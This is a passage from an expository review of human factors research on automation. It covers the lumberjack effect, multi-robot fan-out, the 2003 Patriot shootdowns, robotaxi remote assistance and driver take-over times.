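Another way to keep people involved is to choose a fixed, intermediate level of automation. Mica Endsley and David Kaber tested this in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). They divided a task into monitoring, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out, and gave different parts to the computer. In normal operation, automation helped people most when the computer carried out the actions, but this made it harder for them to recover when the automation failed. When the computer chose among the options, people were more aware of the situation, which is the opposite of what the out-of-the-loop problem would suggest.

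In 2000, Kaber, Onal and Endsley ran a similar experiment with a simulated telerobot (a remote arm partly under computer control) that handled nuclear material. With more computer control, people performed better and found the work easier as long as the automation functioned. But they were less aware of certain problems, reacted more slowly to failures and performed worse during them. They handled failures best if they had been working at the lower intermediate levels, where they still did much of the task themselves.

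### Eighteen experiments combined

Experiments like these were small, and their results often conflicted. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated, and then by result. Conditions whose results did not differ significantly shared a rank.

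Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It takes every pair of conditions, counts the pairs that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the number of pairs. Suppose there are four conditions, from manual to highly automated, and people's performance after a failure ranks 4, 2, 3, 1, with 4 the best. Performance gets worse with more automation in five of the six pairs and better in one, so

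tau = (1 − 5) / 6 ≈ −0.67.

Onnasch and her colleagues averaged tau over the experiments that had measured each outcome:

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Wickens called this pattern the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder. The first result is the most secure. The other averages combine results that differ widely. Awareness, for example, fell with automation in five experiments, showed no effect in four and rose in two, both by Endsley and Kaber. The telerobot experiment fitted the pattern well, with a tau of −0.41 for performance after a failure and −0.63 for awareness.

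The drawbacks of automation seemed to increase sharply when the machine moved from analysing information to selecting actions. In the six experiments that compared automation before and after this point, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and her colleagues suggested that choosing actions helps people remember and understand what is going on. They therefore advised designers to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a difficult take-over would be a serious concern. They also doubted that medium levels of automation were simply best, since every increase seemed to add some risk.

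That is a sensible explanation, but the −0.90 is a weak basis for a design rule. Judging by the individual results, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the same research group in Berlin. Tau also does not measure the size of an effect, so a delay of half a second and a delay of a minute would get the same score if each were statistically significant.

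### The automation conundrum

In 2017, Endsley stated the problem more broadly as the "automation conundrum". The more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its human supervisors are to know what they need to know and be able to take over. The claim about the amount of automation matches the lumberjack effect, and the claim about reliability draws on the complacency experiments, in which people monitored very reliable machines poorly.

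The conundrum describes what happens to the supervisor, so it doesn't automatically favour less automation. A designer who wants to add automation can compare its extra benefit in normal work, *g*, with the extra cost of each failure, *c*. If failures occur at a rate *p*, the addition is worthwhile when

*g* > *p* × *c*.

Suppose a higher level of automation saves one more minute of work an hour but adds 200 minutes to the time lost in each failure. It saves time overall if there is less than one failure in 200 hours. This reasoning is fine for a warehouse but much less reassuring for a nuclear reactor, where a single failure may be unacceptable and nobody knows the probability of failure, *p*, very precisely.

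### Contrary results from nuclear control rooms

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology wanted to know whether the lumberjack effect also occurred among professionals in realistic control rooms. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they reanalysed four experiments on nuclear simulators.

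In a 2009 experiment, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and the operators helped when something failed. Jamieson and Skraaning searched the performance data, recordings and interviews for moments when crews had fallen out of the loop. They identified 17 probable cases and had plant experts examine them, but concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred.

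A more basic problem is that the level of automation is hard to measure. For a 1998 experiment, experts had rated six scenarios as having more or less automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to check these ratings against records of what the plant's automatic devices and operators had done. The results changed depending on whether they counted actions or added up durations, and on which devices they included, so they could justify almost any rating. This undermines attempts to predict performance from the level of automation, but it also makes the prediction hard to test fairly in a working plant.

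Two experiments from 2002 avoided this difficulty by giving people the same computerised procedures with different degrees of automation. In the first, at the French utility EDF, more automation made routine work more efficient but had no detectable effect on workload, awareness or performance after a failure. The participants worked alone and did not have to use the computerised procedures. Their expertise is unclear, because Jamieson and Skraaning describe the participants in one place as mostly engineers and in another as licensed operators.

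The main challenge to the lumberjack effect was Jamieson and Skraaning's *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). They report that licensed crews became more aware of the situation as automation increased, and that the expected effects on workload and failure performance did not appear. The overall test for awareness only just reached statistical significance, but a test for a steady upward trend found a large effect.

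Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, raised five objections:

- The failure was in a valve in the plant, while the computerised procedures kept working.
- The awareness measure asked which plant variables were important, but not what their current values were.
- The operators' own ratings of out-of-the-loop problems did follow the lumberjack pattern.
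- There may have been too few crews to detect a difference.
- Nobody measured routine performance, so the experiment could not show a trade-off.

The first objection is the most serious. An aid that works should help people deal with a broken valve. The lumberjack effect is about what happens when the aid itself stops working or gives bad advice, and the experiment did not test that.

The eight crews that Wickens and colleagues count in each condition illustrate the objection about numbers. Suppose each of eight crews works with both of two degrees of automation, and the true average difference between the two is half the standard deviation of the individual crews' differences. An ordinary *t* test would detect that difference less than a quarter of the time, so a non-significant result would be weak evidence that the degree of automation had no effect.

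Jamieson and Skraaning had a partial answer on awareness, since their measure had responded to differences between scenarios and worked well in another experiment. But an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.

The criticism of the earlier evidence holds up better. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that only four of the 18 experiments used people other than students. Routine performance improved with automation in one of these, got worse in one and did not change in two. Three measured awareness and found no effect. Only one measured performance after the automation broke down, and it also found no effect. This is too little evidence to tell whether automation affects professionals as it affects students. Wickens and colleagues agree that the question remains open for complex, real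 work.

In 2024 the argument shifted to what counts as an automation failure. Jamieson and Skraaning examined several airline accidents and proposed a classification of such failures, which are much more varied than the sudden breakdowns in most experiments. One commentator recommended Bayesian statistics, which can help to distinguish evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence. Another defended the lumberjack effect and repeated that the nuclear experiment was a badly designed test of it.

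### Levels in practice

Some practitioners found the idea of levels too crude for their work. Jamieson and Skraaning quote an FAA working group, which reported that several airlines began with a strict hierarchy of automation levels for their pilots. The airlines dropped it because pilots can combine the autopilot, flight director and automatic throttle in ways that don't fit a single ranking. At a 2014 workshop on oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone in the audience had found levels of automation useful, and nobody said yes.

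A level of automation also leaves many design questions unanswered. When Jamieson and Skraaning worked on concepts for highly automated nuclear plants, they had to decide whether operators should deal with many separate automatic agents or with one that represented them all, and whether one operator or the whole crew should communicate with the automation. The research on levels offered no useful guidance on either question.

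Kaber also doubted that levels predicted performance well, but he wanted to refine them because they were handy and designers had nothing better. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the lack of a replacement was no reason to keep a bad theory. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, thought that changes to the trade-off model could meet some of Kaber's concerns. The dispute is partly about the purpose of the model. Designers may be able to use it to recognise that letting a machine choose actions could make take-overs harder, even if it can't predict how a particular crew will perform.

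### Joint cognitive systems and the substitution myth

A more radical criticism began in 1983, before most of these experiments. Erik Hollnagel and David Woods proposed studying the performance of people and machines together, as one joint cognitive system. They described a cognitive system as one that pursues goals and uses knowledge of itself and its surroundings to plan and change its actions.

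Someone using this approach might ask how a cockpit as a whole keeps track of altitude. The answer could involve a display, the autopilot, a note on a checklist and what the pilots tell each other. Testing the pilots and the autopilot separately could miss a failure that occurs only when information has to pass between them.

The approach led to an attack on the "substitution myth", a term that de Winter and Dodou trace to Sarter, Woods and Charles Billings in 1997. The myth is that a machine can take over one of a person's tasks without changing the rest of the work. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, argue that such a swap is safe only if the parts of a system don't interact, but people and machines interact constantly.

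They cite a 1996 study in which Richard Cook and Woods watched anaesthetic teams adapt to a new monitoring system for heart operations. The system supplied information, but it also created work that its designers had not planned for. Before each operation, technicians had to connect and label the sensors, set them to zero, choose which readings should appear in a certain window and bring that window up on the screen. The teams came to call the result the "normal" screen, although someone had to rebuild it for every patient.

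The mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, in July 2002 shows that parts that each work can still combine to cause a disaster. Instructions from TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, were for the crew of a Russian Tupolev to climb and the crew of a cargo Boeing to descend. A controller who did not know about these instructions told the Tupolev to descend. The Tupolev crew followed the controller and the Boeing crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. The TCAS manoeuvres would have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed them, but the system had no information about the controller's instruction.

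In 2002, Sidney Dekker and Woods concluded that developers should stop asking "who does what" and ask how people and machines can work together. De Winter and Dodou quote Dekker's later argument that using a computer's strengths does not simply replace a human weakness but "creates new human strengths and weaknesses". Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens likewise wrote, in the summary of their own model, that automation changes human activity rather than merely replacing it.

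### What a team player has to do

In 2004, Woods, the psychologist Gary Klein and three colleagues set out ten challenges for making a machine a "team player". Their main requirements were roughly these:

- The machine and the person are committed to coordinating, which includes warning each other before they give up on a task.
- Each can predict what the other will do.
- The person can redirect the machine as priorities change.
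- Each makes its status and intentions clear and can interpret the other's signals.
- They can renegotiate goals when the situation changes.
- The machine helps direct attention to what matters, without making coordination too much work.

By this standard, the autopilot that masked a Boeing 747's loss of engine power in 1985 was a poor team player, because it alerted the crew only when it stopped compensating for the loss.

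One of the easier requirements to meet is showing people what the automation is doing. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that this helped people who worked with automatic plant components. The benefit did not appear in their third experiment, where the automation carried out procedures by itself. That automation acted most like a teammate, so it is where Klein and his colleagues would most want the benefit, though one failed replication doesn't show that such displays are useless.

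### Human variability as an asset

In 2024, Hollnagel and Dekker extended the criticism from automation to human factors as a whole. They argued that the field treats people as unreliable machine parts and tries to make them more uniform through training, procedures, design and automation. They compared some training to what Procrustes, the robber in Greek legend, did when he stretched his guests or cut their legs to fit an iron bed. Training can cut people down by restricting what they do, or stretch them by extending their abilities.

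Their argument rests on the difference between work-as-imagined, which is how designers and managers think a job is done, and work-as-done. No plan can cover every condition workers will meet, so they have to adapt, and most systems function because they do. A company that removes this flexibility also removes what made up for the gaps in the plan.

They also make a formal argument, which treats the machine as a finite automaton. Such a machine has a set of states and a set of inputs it can recognise, and two rules determine what happens:

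next state = λ(current state, input)

output = δ(current state, input).

The machine handles an input properly only if its designer defined that input for the current state. Any other input may have no effect or the wrong one, so the user has to learn to supply the right inputs and, in effect, behave like an automaton too. The Airbus crew at Bangalore had a related difficulty, because selecting a lower altitude was a valid input in two states but led to "open descent" in only one.

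Hollnagel and Dekker are right that successful adaptation often goes unnoticed. They are less fair in presenting Fitts as the source of the idea that people are at best fallible machines. The 1951 report credited people with judgement and improvisation, and recommended giving them active work.

Hollnagel and Dekker cite a book on the Piper Alpha oil platform, where a fire killed 167 people in 1988, as an example of breaking the rules safely. Many workers gathered in the accommodation block, as they had learned to do, and died there, while most of the survivors found their own way off. But adaptation can also make things worse, as when the pilot of Air France 447 departed from procedure and kept raising the nose.

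Suppose a procedure fits 98% of situations. People who always follow it succeed in 99% of those and 20% of the rest. People who always improvise succeed in 95% and 60%. Overall,

following = 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.20 ≈ 97.4%

improvising = 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.60 = 94.3%.

Someone who could always tell whether the procedure fitted, and improvised only when it didn't, would succeed about 98.2% of the time. On these invented figures, flexibility helps only people who can recognise when they need it. Hollnagel and Dekker accept that organisations should keep variability within acceptable limits. They don't explain how to set the limits, although they suggest asking workers which obstacles the organisation puts in their way.

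### Who does what is still a question

Engineers reply to Dekker and Woods that a designer still has to decide which tasks the machine will perform. De Winter and Dodou had made the same reply to Jordan's idea of complementarity. A collision-avoidance system either can or can't fly the manoeuvre, and a designer who refuses to allocate the task leaves it to the pilot.

After the Überlingen collision, international rules made it clearer that pilots must follow TCAS even if a controller tells them otherwise. This clarified the allocation of authority, but the remedy also needed better coordination. Pilots have to tell the controller that they are following TCAS, because otherwise the controller may keep giving instructions based on an outdated plan.

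"Teamwork" is also hard to test. If a team fails, a supporter of the theory can always say that its teamwork was poor. To avoid this, researchers have to measure teamwork independently of the outcome, which they can do for some of the requirements. Sarter and Woods had already measured predictability, in effect, when they asked pilots what the automation would do next. A researcher could also time how long it takes someone to redirect a machine. It is much harder to define a machine's commitment to a shared goal, or to measure it. Jamieson and Skraaning criticized levels, but they also warned against replacing them with another single idea such as teamwork or trust.

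Both sides agree that automation changes human work and that people often struggle to take over from it. They disagree about how much a designer can predict from a description of the allocation. Researchers who use stages and levels think designers can predict general tendencies from it before anyone builds the system. Their critics think the important effects depend on details of the work, which designers discover by watching people and trying out prototypes.

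Across laboratory tasks, more automation tends to come with worse performance after a breakdown, but nobody has shown that this tendency is strong enough to predict what will happen in a particular control room. A designer can reasonably use the stages of automation to choose what to try first, then test that choice with experienced operators, including when the automation itself fails.

Later methods combine the two approaches. In "coactive design", which Matthew Johnson and colleagues published in 2014, designers break a job into small tasks and list what each one requires. For each requirement, they first ask whether the person or the machine can meet it alone, which is the question Dekker and Woods wanted to abandon. They then ask whether the other could help, and what the two would need to see, predict and control about each other to give that help. Two of Klein's co-authors on the team-player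 paper helped to develop the method. Johnson's team used it in a US government robotics competition and came second in the 2015 final, though it is not known how much the method contributed.

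## One supervisor for many machines or very fast ones, 1990 to 2026

An airline pilot or a plant operator usually supervises one system. In the early 2000s, each military drone needed several people, and the US Department of Defense wanted one person to control several drones instead. Robotics researchers wanted the same for search and rescue, where one rescuer might send a team of robots through a damaged building. Both groups needed a way to estimate how many machines one person could supervise.

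### Neglect time and fan-out

Researchers at Brigham Young University in Utah based their estimate on two quantities, which Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, define formally. Neglect time is how long a person can expect to ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person must then spend with the robot to bring its performance back up. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, use "fan-out" for the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. For identical robots that work independently,

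fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

With a neglect time of 120 seconds and an interaction time of 30 seconds, fan-out is 120/30 + 1 = 5. While one robot works unattended for 120 seconds, the person can help four others for 30 seconds each and then return to the first.

Crandall and colleagues extended the idea to mixed teams. A person can manage such a team only if each robot's neglect time is at least as long as the interaction times of all the others combined. Suppose two robots have the values above and a third can work alone for only 40 seconds. Helping the first two takes 60 seconds, so the third will need help before the person gets back to it. That one robot makes the team of three unmanageable, even though the person could have managed five robots like the first two.

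A designer can raise fan-out by making robots more independent, and many of the methods that help an operator cope with transmission delay also help raise fan-out. But longer neglect time is a poor goal by itself. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, because the robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle. They also note that a very independent robot may need such complicated instructions that the operator saves no effort.

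The formula also wrongly treats neglect time as a property of the robot. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, first measured it by giving simulated robots random goals and timing how long they kept making progress. These times were consistently longer than the times people left the robots alone. People redirected a robot when they saw it heading for a dead end, and gave it short, easy goals because they did not trust it with long ones.

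Olsen and Wood therefore switched to activity time, which runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or gets a new command. They divided this by interaction time to get fan-out. If the robots above stand still while the person instructs them, their activity time is 120 seconds and fan-out is 4. If they keep working during the instructions, their activity time is 150 seconds and fan-out is 5. The person supervises five robots in both cases, but in the first only four are working at any moment.

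Interaction time also varies. It includes deciding which robot to help, remembering what that robot was doing, working out the problem and entering the command. The first two steps take longer as the team grows. If managing five robots raises the interaction time from 30 to 40 seconds, fan-out falls to 120/40 + 1 = 4, and the person can no longer keep up with five.

### Vehicles that have to wait

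Five robots fit the example only if they need help in perfect rotation. If each needs help a fifth of the time, at random moments, then two or more need it at once about 26% of the time:

1 − 0.8⁵ − 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.26.

This is before counting the extra time that robots spend waiting for help, which makes such overlaps more frequent.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting to the formula. A vehicle may wait in a queue because the operator is busy with another one. It may also wait because the operator has lost track of the situation and hasn't noticed that it needs help. With both delays combined as waiting time,

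fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

The waiting times in this example are invented:

| Waiting time per request | Calculation | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120/30 + 1 | 5 |
| 15 s in a queue | 120/45 + 1 | 3.7 |
| 15 s in a queue and 45 s unnoticed | 120/90 + 1 | 2.3 |

The new formula is rough. It counts some time twice, because a vehicle waiting in a queue is usually waiting while the operator helps another, and that help is already counted as interaction time. Waiting also matters more for some vehicles than for others. A drone can often circle safely for a minute, but it may not survive a minute in range of enemy missiles. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit on how many vehicles a person could control, not as an exact prediction.

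To see how much difference waiting makes, they had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones that were attacking enemy air defences. Everyone flew two half-hour missions, one with 7 events that required a change of plan and one with 13. Three people worked with each of four aids:

- A table of each drone's schedule.
- The same schedule drawn as a timeline.
- The timeline with warnings of busy periods ahead and suggestions for avoiding them.
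- The timeline with automatic arming and firing, which the operator had 30 seconds to veto.

Including waiting times reduced the estimated capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the aid, with the smallest reduction for automatic firing. Problems that nobody had noticed accounted for 63% of the waiting in the easier mission and 72% in the harder one. A faster way of entering commands would therefore have removed only a small part of the delay.

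The people who were warned of busy periods struggled most in the harder mission, even though the warnings were meant to prevent overload. They kept trying to perfect the schedule while neglecting the drones. Only three people used each aid, so the result could partly reflect who happened to be in the group. Cummings and Mitchell also counted a problem as unnoticed whenever the operator was doing nothing else about any drone, but the operator may have been thinking silently for some of that time.

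Cummings and Mitchell cite earlier studies in which people's performance fell significantly once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Each robot in the original example takes up 20% of the operator's time, so five would take up all of it. An operator who stays below 70% can handle only three.

### Four hours with very little to do

Vehicles that act more independently reduce the risk of overload but can leave the supervisor with almost nothing to do. Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues studied this with a four-hour simulation in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013). Each participant supervised four vehicles searching for targets, and the software prompted them for a decision about a new plan only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes.

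*Assessing the impact of low workload in supervisory control of networked unmanned vehicles*, a master's thesis on the experiment, describes 30 participants who sat three to a room. They could talk, eat, read, use their phones or go online. There were only four targets to find, and a new one became detectable each hour.

Video recordings showed that the participants gave the simulation their full attention for 34% of the session and divided their attention for another 22%. For the remaining 44% they were distracted, meaning they weren't watching the simulation at all. Full attention declined over the first three hours and then levelled off. The required work took about 2% of the session, but participants found extra things to do in the simulation and were busy for about 11% in total.

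The best performer paid attention for most of the session. The runner-up was distracted for about a third of it but scored only 1% lower, because he regularly switched back to the simulation for long enough to help the automation. Four of the top five performers were distracted for more than a third of the session.

MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag* reported that operators performed better with a little distraction. The experiment doesn't show this, because it allowed every operator distractions and had no comparison group without them. Operators who paid more attention also tended to perform better, although the correlation was modest (0.37). A more cautious reading is that some people can look away often without doing much worse, if they look back at the right times.

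People who interacted more with the simulation were better at finding and destroying targets, but they interrupted the automation's work and made it worse at tracking targets it had already found. Advice to keep supervisors active goes back to the Fitts report, but this finding complicates it, because the activity has to be useful to the system as well as interesting to the person.

These participants did better on some measures and worse on others than participants in an earlier study with a moderate workload. The evidence that too little work harms attention is therefore stronger than the evidence that it harms results. Still, operators with either too much or too little work can fail to notice that a vehicle needs help.

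Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues tried using sound alerts to bring people's attention back. Each participant did one four-hour session with the alerts and one without. *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control* (2013) reports that the alerts could help people who were distracted for much of the time but might not suit those who could concentrate for long periods. Selecting attentive people is another option. The top performers in the first experiment tended to be conscientious, but Cummings told MIT News that conscientious people might also hesitate to fire a weapon.

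### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A supervisor with only one machine to watch can still have too little time. The US Army's Patriot air-defence system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them automatically and launches missiles to destroy them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people on board. The two shootdowns were 18% of Patriot's engagements in the war's combat phase. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory with long experience of the system, attributes them in *Patriot Wars* to a complex mix of human and machine failures.

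The flyingpenguin blog post *Hegseth Bans AI Safety, Three F-15E Shot Down by Friendly Fire* gives more detail about the minute before the first launch, though it is a weaker source than the Army's own analysts. By its account, the system classified the Tornado as an incoming missile, and the Patriot crew had about 60 seconds to decide whether it was one. The equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had lost power without the Tornado's crew knowing. The Patriot unit had just arrived and did not yet have full communications.

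Sixty seconds was enough time for the crew to press a button, but to reject the classification they needed evidence against it, and the lack of a friendly signal seemed to support the classification. Looking more carefully at the same display would not have helped much. Calling someone with a wider view of the air traffic might have helped, but the unit would have had difficulty reaching one.

On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down the F/A-18, which the system had also classified as a missile. Between the two shootdowns, a US Air Force F-16 pilot found that a Patriot radar had locked on to his aircraft. He fired a missile at the radar and destroyed its antenna.

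The crews' training had not prepared them well for this kind of decision. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly for ballistic missiles over the previous 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of friendly and enemy aircraft had "atrophied". The briefing includes no measurement of this, but the explanation is plausible because crews seldom have to ask whether a ballistic missile is friendly.

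Experience with real missiles can also lead a crew to trust the system's classifications too much in other conditions. As an invented example, suppose the system mistakes one friendly flight in 500 for a missile. In an exercise with no friendly aircraft, every missile warning would be right. On a day with 1,000 friendly flights and two enemy missiles, the system would mistake about two friendly flights for missiles, so half its warnings would be wrong. The Iraq war put large numbers of friendly aircraft in front of Patriot's radars.

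In 2004, a team from the Army Research Laboratory began reviewing the shootdowns at the request of Michael Vane, the general in charge of air defence artillery. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, Vane was worried about a "lack of vigilance" among the crews and an "unwarranted trust in automation". He had these concerns before the review, so they are not evidence that the crews were complacent. The team read documents, interviewed people who knew the system, and watched crews train and operate it. Its recommendations covered command and control as well as training.

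The Army's board of inquiry also wanted another look at how much expertise people needed to operate such a lethal system. A test unit later completed the scheduled training for a new version of Patriot's software, but its individuals and crews did not reach the required standard.

### Remote helpers for driverless taxis

Driverless taxis have no one at the wheel to take over, unlike automated cars whose drivers serve as a fallback. When a taxi's software can't handle a situation, it can request help from a person in a remote centre. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes these arrangements at seven US companies that develop automated vehicles. The companies supplied the figures, and Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, is a critic who wants stricter regulation.

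Remote staff generally answer questions, approve a manoeuvre or explain a confusing scene while the car's software continues to steer, brake and accelerate. Tesla is an exception because its staff can take control and drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour. Waymo, the largest operator, explained in Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* that only a US-based team that handles crashes and other incidents can move a stopped vehicle.

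Waymo reported having about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 taxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). That is about 43 taxis per person, far more than the four drones in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment. But the assistants respond to requests for help from the cars, whereas the drone operators also had to notice problems themselves.

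None of the seven companies told Markey how often its cars ask for help, but Waymo's staffing sets a limit. Seventy people working for an hour provide 252,000 seconds of attention, or

252,000 / 3,000 = 84 seconds per taxi.

If an average request took 30 seconds, the assistants could handle at most 2.8 requests per taxi per hour, or about two if they were kept busy less than 70% of the time. If part of the fleet was parked, the limit for each taxi on the road would be higher. The calculation gives only a maximum, and the actual number of requests could be far lower.

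Sharing the assistants across the fleet greatly reduces queues. In a standard model where requests arrive at random, a request to a single assistant who is busy 70% of the time has a 70% chance of waiting. If 70 equally busy assistants can each take any request, the chance is about 0.3%.

This advantage disappears if many cars need help for the same reason. Suppose a power cut puts out a city's traffic lights and 300 taxis ask for help at once. With 70 assistants and 30 seconds per request, the last taxis would wait about two minutes. Several companies told Markey that cars are often designed to pull over or stop somewhere safe if they can't reach an assistant in time. That protects the passengers, though hundreds of stopped taxis could block traffic.

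The companies also reported different transmission delays:

| Company | One-way delay it reported |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms on average, 500 ms at worst |
| Waymo | 150 ms to US staff, 250 ms to staff overseas |
| Nuro | 200 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to assistant, 80 ms back |
| Zoox | 333 ms at worst |
| Aurora and Tesla | No figure |

A round trip to Waymo's overseas staff takes half a second if the delay is the same in both directions, and a taxi moving at 30 miles an hour covers about 6.7 metres in that time. Markey's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The report found no research or federal standard that sets a limit on delay for remote advice.

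Delay probably matters much less for advice. An assistant may need several seconds to understand a scene, so another tenth of a second adds little, and a car that has stopped to ask can wait. Delay is still a problem if the scene changes before the answer arrives. Tesla's missing figure matters more because its staff can drive the cars directly.

Markey also objected that half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and need only a local driving licence. A US licence would show that they had learned American traffic rules, though Waymo could also test them on those rules directly.

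All seven companies assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. His report gives a counterexample from a National Transportation Safety Board investigation. A Waymo car relied on incorrect information from an assistant and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. Markey asked whether delay or the assistant's lack of a US licence had contributed, but his account doesn't show that either did.

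The incident reveals a weakness in the assurance. Bainbridge argued that an operator can't properly check a computer that makes better decisions than the operator does. Here the car has to check the person, and it may have requested help because its software could not interpret the scene. It can reject advice to drive into an obstacle its sensors detect, but it is much less able to reject a wrong answer to the question it could not resolve.

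## Drivers as the fallback for automated cars, 2016 to 2026

A driverless taxi can stop and wait for a remote assistant. Most cars that steer themselves still rely on the driver to take over, who may have only a few seconds to act and has far less training than an airline pilot.

### Three arrangements

SAE International, an engineering society, publishes a six-level scale of driving automation, from 0 to 5. Levels 2, 3 and 4 make very different demands on the driver:

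| Arrangement | What the driver must do | What it assumes about attention |
|---|---|---|
| Partial automation (Level 2) | Watch the road at all times and step in without being asked | People can keep watching while the car does nearly all the work |
| Conditional automation (Level 3) | Respond when the car asks | People can do something else and still get ready to drive within seconds |
| High automation (Level 4) | Nothing, on the roads and in the conditions the system is designed for | Nothing, because the car must reach a safe stop by itself |

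In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) places the main division between Levels 2 and 3. Systems up to Level 2 assist a driver who remains responsible for noticing hazards. From Level 3 upwards, the system is responsible for avoiding hazards while it is in control.

Drivers can easily overlook this distinction, because a Level 2 car on a clear motorway behaves much like a Level 3 car. *Is partially automated driving a bad idea* argues that official definitions left the driver's role open to interpretation, and that people may gradually stop monitoring the car and simply ride in it. The *Preface to the Special Issue* on driver monitoring systems lists misunderstandings about what the car can do and confusion about which mode it is in as common problems with Level 2. Airline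 pilots had the same two problems, but their employers trained and tested them.

### How long a take-over takes

In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies covering 4,556 participants. They defined take-over time as the interval between a take-over request or critical event and the driver's first intervention, such as braking or steering.

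The studies reported 520 average times, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Much of this variation comes from differences in what the experimenters asked drivers to do. The experiment with the longest average gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry.

To find out what lengthens the response, Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same study and averaged the differences:

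| Comparison | Average change in take-over time |
|---|---|
| Long time available, compared with short | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, compared with not holding one | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with alert and doing nothing else | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic, compared with none | +0.49 s |
| Hands-free visual task, compared with no task | +0.29 s |
| A request to take over, compared with no request | −0.58 s |
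| Second take-over, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Request by sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal only | −1.41 s |

The results for closed eyes, traffic and the type of signal come from five or fewer studies each. Age had no consistent effect.

Zhang and colleagues also fitted a model in which each factor multiplies the take-over time. In an urgent situation, a driver who is looking at a mounted screen and hears a request takes about 2.15 seconds. Holding the device multiplies this by 1.26, and having to allow for other road users multiplies it by 1.20:

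2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20 ≈ 3.25 seconds.

At 70 miles an hour, a car travels 31.3 metres a second. During an average take-over of 2.72 seconds, it covers

31.3 × 2.72 ≈ 85 metres,

and the driver has only begun to act. Stopping with firm braking of 7 metres per second squared takes another 70 metres, for a total of about 155.

These are averages, but crashes depend on the slowest drivers, as Zhang and colleagues point out. The averages also usually left out people who never responded. Nearly all the studies used simulators, where a late response hurts nobody, and many asked people to take over repeatedly, which makes them faster. In several studies, drivers with little time reacted quickly but braked or swerved dangerously.

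Designers would therefore be mistaken to aim simply for the shortest take-over time. Drivers who have longer use the extra time to check their mirrors and adjust their seat. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, 2025) summarises the meta-analysis as linking longer time budgets to slower but better take-overs. According to one earlier review, less than seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver, while another put an adequate time at ten seconds.

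A car travelling at 70 miles an hour covers 313 metres in ten seconds. The long-range radar on the Uber test car described below reached 180 metres, less than six seconds' travel at that speed. A Level 3 car with such a radar could give the driver ten seconds' notice of the end of a mapped motorway, but not of a stationary lorry. International rules for Level 3 motorway systems therefore require the car to handle emergencies itself while it waits for the driver to take over. It must normally give the driver at least ten seconds to do so before it begins to stop by itself.

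A Level 2 car does not have to warn the driver of a problem, so the driver has to notice it. This is where the out-of-the-loop problem matters most. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, people first braked or steered significantly later, and came closer to a collision, when the car was driving than when they were.

### Watching the road and still hitting something

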